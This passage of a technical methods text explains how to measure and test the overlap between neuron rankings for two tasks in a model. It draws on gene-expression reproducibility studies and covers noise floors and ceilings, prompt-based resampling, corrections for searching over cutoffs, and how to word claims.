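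The MicroArray Quality Control project later used the same kind of plot to compare ranking rules. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity of lists* (Shi, Jones and colleagues, 2008) ranked the same genes by the size of the change in activity and by its statistical significance. Ranking by size produced lists that overlapped by nearly 90% between sites on most platforms, even with only 20 genes. Ranking by significance produced an overlap of 20–40% for lists of up to 100 genes, which approached 90% only after several thousand genes. A comparison at 5,000 genes alone could have missed most of this difference.

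Simulations by Shi and colleagues support the earlier warning that a stable ranking can still select the wrong genes. Ranking genes by significance gave low overlap but very few false positives, while ranking them by size of change alone gave many false positives when most of the true changes were small.

Shi and colleagues counted a gene as shared only if its activity changed in the same direction in both lists, so random lists that included every gene overlapped by 50%, not 100%. If a researcher ranks neurons by absolute score and requires matching signs, the chance line is likewise at about q/2, provided positive and negative scores are equally common.

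The reference line can also come from comparisons that researchers already trust. *Evaluation of gene expression data generated from expired Affymetrix GeneChip® microarrays* used the average overlap between established platforms, with confidence limits, to judge whether microarrays past their expiry date still worked. For neurons, the reference line could be the overlap between two versions of one task.

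### Between the floor and the ceiling

The floor and ceiling put the observed overlap on a scale from 0 to 1:

position = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

This is Kuncheva's corrected index with the measured floor in place of chance and the measured ceiling in place of complete overlap. The position is 0 when the observed overlap is what noise alone would produce, and 1 when the two tasks overlap as much as two measurements of the same task.

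Like the overlap divided by its ceiling, the position isn't the share of neurons the tasks have in common. It can also change with the cutoff even when the relation between the tasks doesn't. The table below extends the earlier example of two tasks with a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5. The noise is equal in every neuron, and the positions come from unrounded values.

| Cutoff | True overlap | Floor | Observed | Ceiling | Position |
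|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 38% | 1% | 8.7% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 56% | 10% | 27% | 32% | 0.74 |

A rise in overlap from 0.53 to 0.74 is therefore not evidence that agreement between the tasks is stronger among their moderately important neurons than among their top ones.

The scale becomes unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together. With a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 14%, an error of one percentage point in the observed overlap moves the position by 0.25. The floor and ceiling are always close at the loosest cutoffs, where both approach 100%, and they can also be close at strict cutoffs if a few noisy neurons dominate every ranking. In the extreme case, where no neuron matters and the ceiling equals the floor, the position is zero divided by zero. Leaving a gap in the position curve at such cutoffs is better than plotting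 a meaningless value.

Positions outside 0 to 1 usually indicate a problem with the measurements. A position above 1 can occur when two tasks use the same prompts and so share noise that the split halves don't. A clearly negative position suggests that the scoring rule selects against shared neurons, as Armstrong and colleagues' rule did for languages.

### Resampling prompts

The curve also needs an error band, which the researcher should compute by resampling prompts, not neurons. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. The researcher has scored every neuron in the model, so there is no larger population of neurons to generalize to. Resampling neurons would also treat them as independent, but one unusual prompt can change thousands of scores together, so the band would usually be much too narrow.

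The standard resampling method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws prompts with replacement, as many as in the original sample, and reruns the analysis on each draw. It works poorly for rankings. Hall and Miller (2009) showed in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* that the usual version can be inconsistent, so its estimate of a rank's uncertainty may not converge to the correct value as the data grow.

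The bootstrap also biases overlap curves downward, because the measured scores already contain noise and each resample adds about as much again. In the example above, the added noise lowers the correlation between the two tasks' scores from 0.40 to 0.27. The bootstrap overlaps at the top 1% would then average 4.7%, compared with an observed overlap of 8.7%. A band built from the middle 95% of the bootstrap curves could lie entirely below the observed curve.

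Leaving out a few prompts at a time adds much less noise. The researcher divides each task's prompts into, say, 20 blocks and recalculates the curve 20 times, leaving out one block from each task every time. With g blocks, the standard error at each cutoff is approximately

√[ (g − 1)/g × Σ (f_j − f̄)² ]

where f_j is the overlap without block j and f̄ is the average of these overlaps. A band of two standard errors on either side of the observed curve is then a rough 95% interval at each cutoff. It is least reliable at small k, where a single neuron changes f noticeably.

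If both tasks use the same prompts, each block should contain the same prompts for both. If the claim is about a task in general rather than one set of templates, each block should be a whole template.

### Searching for the best cutoff

A 95% band at each cutoff applies only to a cutoff chosen in advance, so a researcher cannot validly look along the curve, pick the most striking k and report the p-value there.

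Overlaps at neighbouring cutoffs are strongly correlated, because the top 1,100 neurons include all of the top 1,000. For two unrelated rankings, the correlation between the numbers of shared neurons at cutoffs k₁ and k₂ is about k₁/k₂, if k₁ is smaller than k₂ and both are small compared with the pool. The correlation is 0.91 for cutoffs of 1,000 and 1,100, but only 0.10 for 1,000 and 10,000. An excess overlap that arises by chance can therefore persist over a long stretch of the curve and look like a consistent finding.

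This correlation also means that testing 9,000 neighbouring cutoffs raises the chance of a false positive far less than running 9,000 independent tests would, so dividing the significance level by 9,000 would be much too strict. But some correction is necessary. If a researcher tests the overlap between two unrelated rankings of 100,000 neurons at the 5% level and can choose any k from 1,000 to 10,000, the chance that at least one k will give a significant result is more than 30%.

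A permutation test on the maximum corrects for the search by giving random data the same freedom:

1. Fix the range of cutoffs before looking at the curve.
2. Produce 999 null curves by flipping signs, keeping each set of flips the same at every cutoff.
3. At each cutoff, find the mean and standard deviation of the null curves. Use them to express the observed curve and every null curve in standard deviations above the mean.
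4. Record the highest value that each curve reaches anywhere in the range.
5. Count the null curves whose maximum is at least as high as the observed maximum, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the corrected p-value.

Suppose the observed curve peaks at k = 3,000, where it is 2.6 standard deviations above the null mean. That height would give a p-value of about 0.005 at a cutoff chosen in advance. If 80 of the 999 null curves reach 2.6 at some cutoff in the range, the corrected p-value is (80 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.081, and the peak is no longer significant at the 5% level.

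The same null curves can be used to draw a line on the plot that only about 5% of them cross anywhere in the range. The line is the null mean plus c standard deviations at each cutoff, where c is the 50th-highest of the 999 maxima. For unrelated rankings of 100,000 neurons and cutoffs from 1,000 to 10,000, c is about 2.8, compared with 1.6 for a single cutoff. If the range includes cutoffs where random sets would share less than about one neuron, a single shared neuron can look extreme. In that case, it works better to use p-values instead of standard deviations at each cutoff, and to take each curve's smallest p-value instead of its highest peak.

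The test also works for groups of tasks. To extend Han and colleagues' test to all cutoffs, one would apply each shuffle of the domain labels to the whole curve and record the largest standardized gap between average overlap within domains and across domains. Their conclusion would hold after correcting for the four cutoffs they tested, because multiplying a p-value below 0.0001 by four still gives less than 0.0004.

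Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2018) addressed a related search problem in *Segmented correspondence curve regression model for quantifying reproducibility of high-throughput experiments*. They tested whether the pattern of agreement between two replicates changes between strong and weak signals at an unknown point. They based their test statistic on the highest likelihood ratio over all candidate points and compared it with the maximum expected when there is no change.

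### Where the agreement ends

A significant overlap at k = 1,000 can come mostly from the highest-ranked neurons, so it doesn't show that the two tasks' rankings are still similar near rank 1,000. In the crossing example, pair 1 shares 59 of its top 1,000 neurons, about six times the chance value, but 50 of them come from the top 100. Gene researchers developed several ways to find the rank where such similarity ends.

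In *New comparative genomics approach reveals a conserved health span signature across species*, Antosh, Fox and colleagues (2011) used the data to choose the length of the lists. They compared the genes that respond to treatments thought to prolong healthy life, such as a restricted diet. Their method starts at the top of both rankings, adds genes in steps, and stops when either the total overlap or its latest increase could be due to chance. For a restricted diet, it found 3,205 shared genes between two strains of fruit fly but only 78 between two sets of tissue from one strain.

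With steps of 100, this rule would usually stop at k = 100 for pair 1, because the next 100 ranks add only about 0.3 shared neurons. For pair 2, whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 throughout, it would typically continue past k = 10,000. The rule therefore distinguishes a small shared core from broad similarity. Because it tests the cutoffs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, the probability that unrelated rankings pass the first step is at most the significance level. But the result depends on the step size, and a chance failure at one step can end the list early.

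Li, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring reproducibility of high-throughput experiments*, instead plot a correspondence curve, which shows the share of the whole pool that is in both top sets. This share is q × f, which equals q if the rankings are identical and q² if they are unrelated. The curve's slope is more useful than its height because the slope reflects only the neurons near the cutoff. The slope is 1 for identical rankings and 2q for unrelated ones.

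Suppose two tasks rank their top 1% of neurons identically and the rest independently. At a cutoff of 2%, f is still about 50%, because half of each set comes from the identical part. The slope has already dropped from 1 to 0.02, since hardly any of the newly added neurons are shared. In real data the slope is noisy, so the curve needs smoothing first.

Li and colleagues designed the method for two replicates of one experiment, where a loss of agreement suggests that the rankings have reached noise. Rankings for two different tasks can also stop agreeing because the tasks rely on different neurons. Plotting the slope for split halves of each task as well can help distinguish these explanations. If the rankings from the halves still agree at ranks where those from the two tasks no longer do, noise does not explain the disagreement between tasks.

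A third approach directly estimates the rank at which two rankings stop agreeing. In *Moderate-Deviation-Based Inference for Random Degeneration in Paired Rank Lists*, Hall and Schimek (2012) record whether the rankings agree on each item as a sequence of ones and zeros, then estimate where the sequence becomes random. According to the software guide *TopKLists* (Schimek, Budinska and colleagues, 2022), an item counts as a one if its two ranks differ by no more than a chosen distance.

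This replaces the choice of k with the choice of other parameters. In the guide's simulated example, the sequence becomes random at position 31, but the estimates ranged from 30 to 37 over 65 settings of one tuning parameter, and 43 of them were 35 or higher. Neuron rankings would also need a very large allowed distance. At a reliability of 0.5, 87% of the neurons in one measurement's top 1% fall outside the top 1% in the next, so a small distance would record disagreement almost everywhere. Sampath and Verducci's *Is There a Partial Consensus Ordering Between Rankings?* addresses the same problem with a smoothed local estimate of agreement.

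### Three objections

When a researcher reports overlap at a single cutoff, readers can't check whether they tried several. A full curve still lets researchers emphasize the stretch that suits their argument, but readers can see whether that stretch is typical. Fixing the range of cutoffs in advance and using the maximum test limit the remaining room for selective reading.

Researchers who report the whole curve can still choose a scoring method after seeing the results, a practice Boulesteix and Slawski say "should be banned". When they ranked genes in one leukaemia dataset by five criteria, only one gene appeared in all five top-ten lists. A neuron study should therefore fix its scoring method in advance or show a separate curve for each method.

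Another objection is that causal experiments can provide a better cutoff. A researcher can keep adding neurons in rank order until the model performs the task nearly as well as the full model, and use that number as k. This justifies a cutoff better than convention does. Irizarry and colleagues also had a reason beyond convention to stop at 100 genes, because they didn't expect more than that to differ between their samples.

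However, the researcher still has to choose how much performance to preserve, and 90% and 99% may give very different values of k. The result also depends on how the researcher disables the other neurons. If neurons can substitute for one another, as genes did in the cancer studies, there may be more than one smallest sufficient set.

Causal cutoffs, such as the values of k needed to preserve 90%, 95% and 99% of performance, work best as marks on the overlap curve. If the curve is flat across these three values, the choice among them makes little difference. If it is steep, readers need to see all three overlaps. When the two tasks need different numbers of neurons, a and b, the researcher can count the neurons that rank in the top a for the first task and the top b for the second, then compare that count with ab/N, the overlap expected by chance among N neurons.

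Readers still need one number to remember or to use in a table, and the overlap at a cutoff fixed in advance or a rank-biased overlap can serve the purpose. If one task pair's curve lies above another's at every cutoff, any weighted average of the overlap fractions will put the pairs in the same order. If the curves cross, the order depends on the weights, so the number should be reported with the plot.

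### Wording the claim

The evidence needed for a claim depends on how many cutoffs it covers. A claim that a result holds "at every cutoff" should always state the range, because all overlap curves meet when the cutoff includes every neuron. It needs no correction for multiple tests. Every cutoff in the range has to pass, so testing more cutoffs makes the claim harder to establish. If the researcher chose a stretch of cutoffs by looking at the curve, a claim about that stretch does need the correction, because only the best part of the curve has to pass.

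| Scope | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every cutoff in a range | A significant result at each cutoff | "Tasks A and B share more neurons than tasks C and D at every cutoff from 0.05% to 5%." |
| A stretch found in the data | The maximum test over the full range searched | "Overlap exceeds the noise floor between k = 2,000 and k = 5,000 (searched from 1,000 to 10,000; corrected p = 0.02)." |
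| One cutoff | A cutoff fixed in advance, with its floor and ceiling | "At the top 1%, the tasks share 8.7% of their neurons (noise floor 1%, ceiling 13%)." |

A study that tested only a few cutoffs should list them. For example, Han and colleagues' result supports the claim that overlap is higher within domains than across them "at 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%". A claim such as "the tasks use different neurons" is too vague for another researcher to check because it gives no cutoff.
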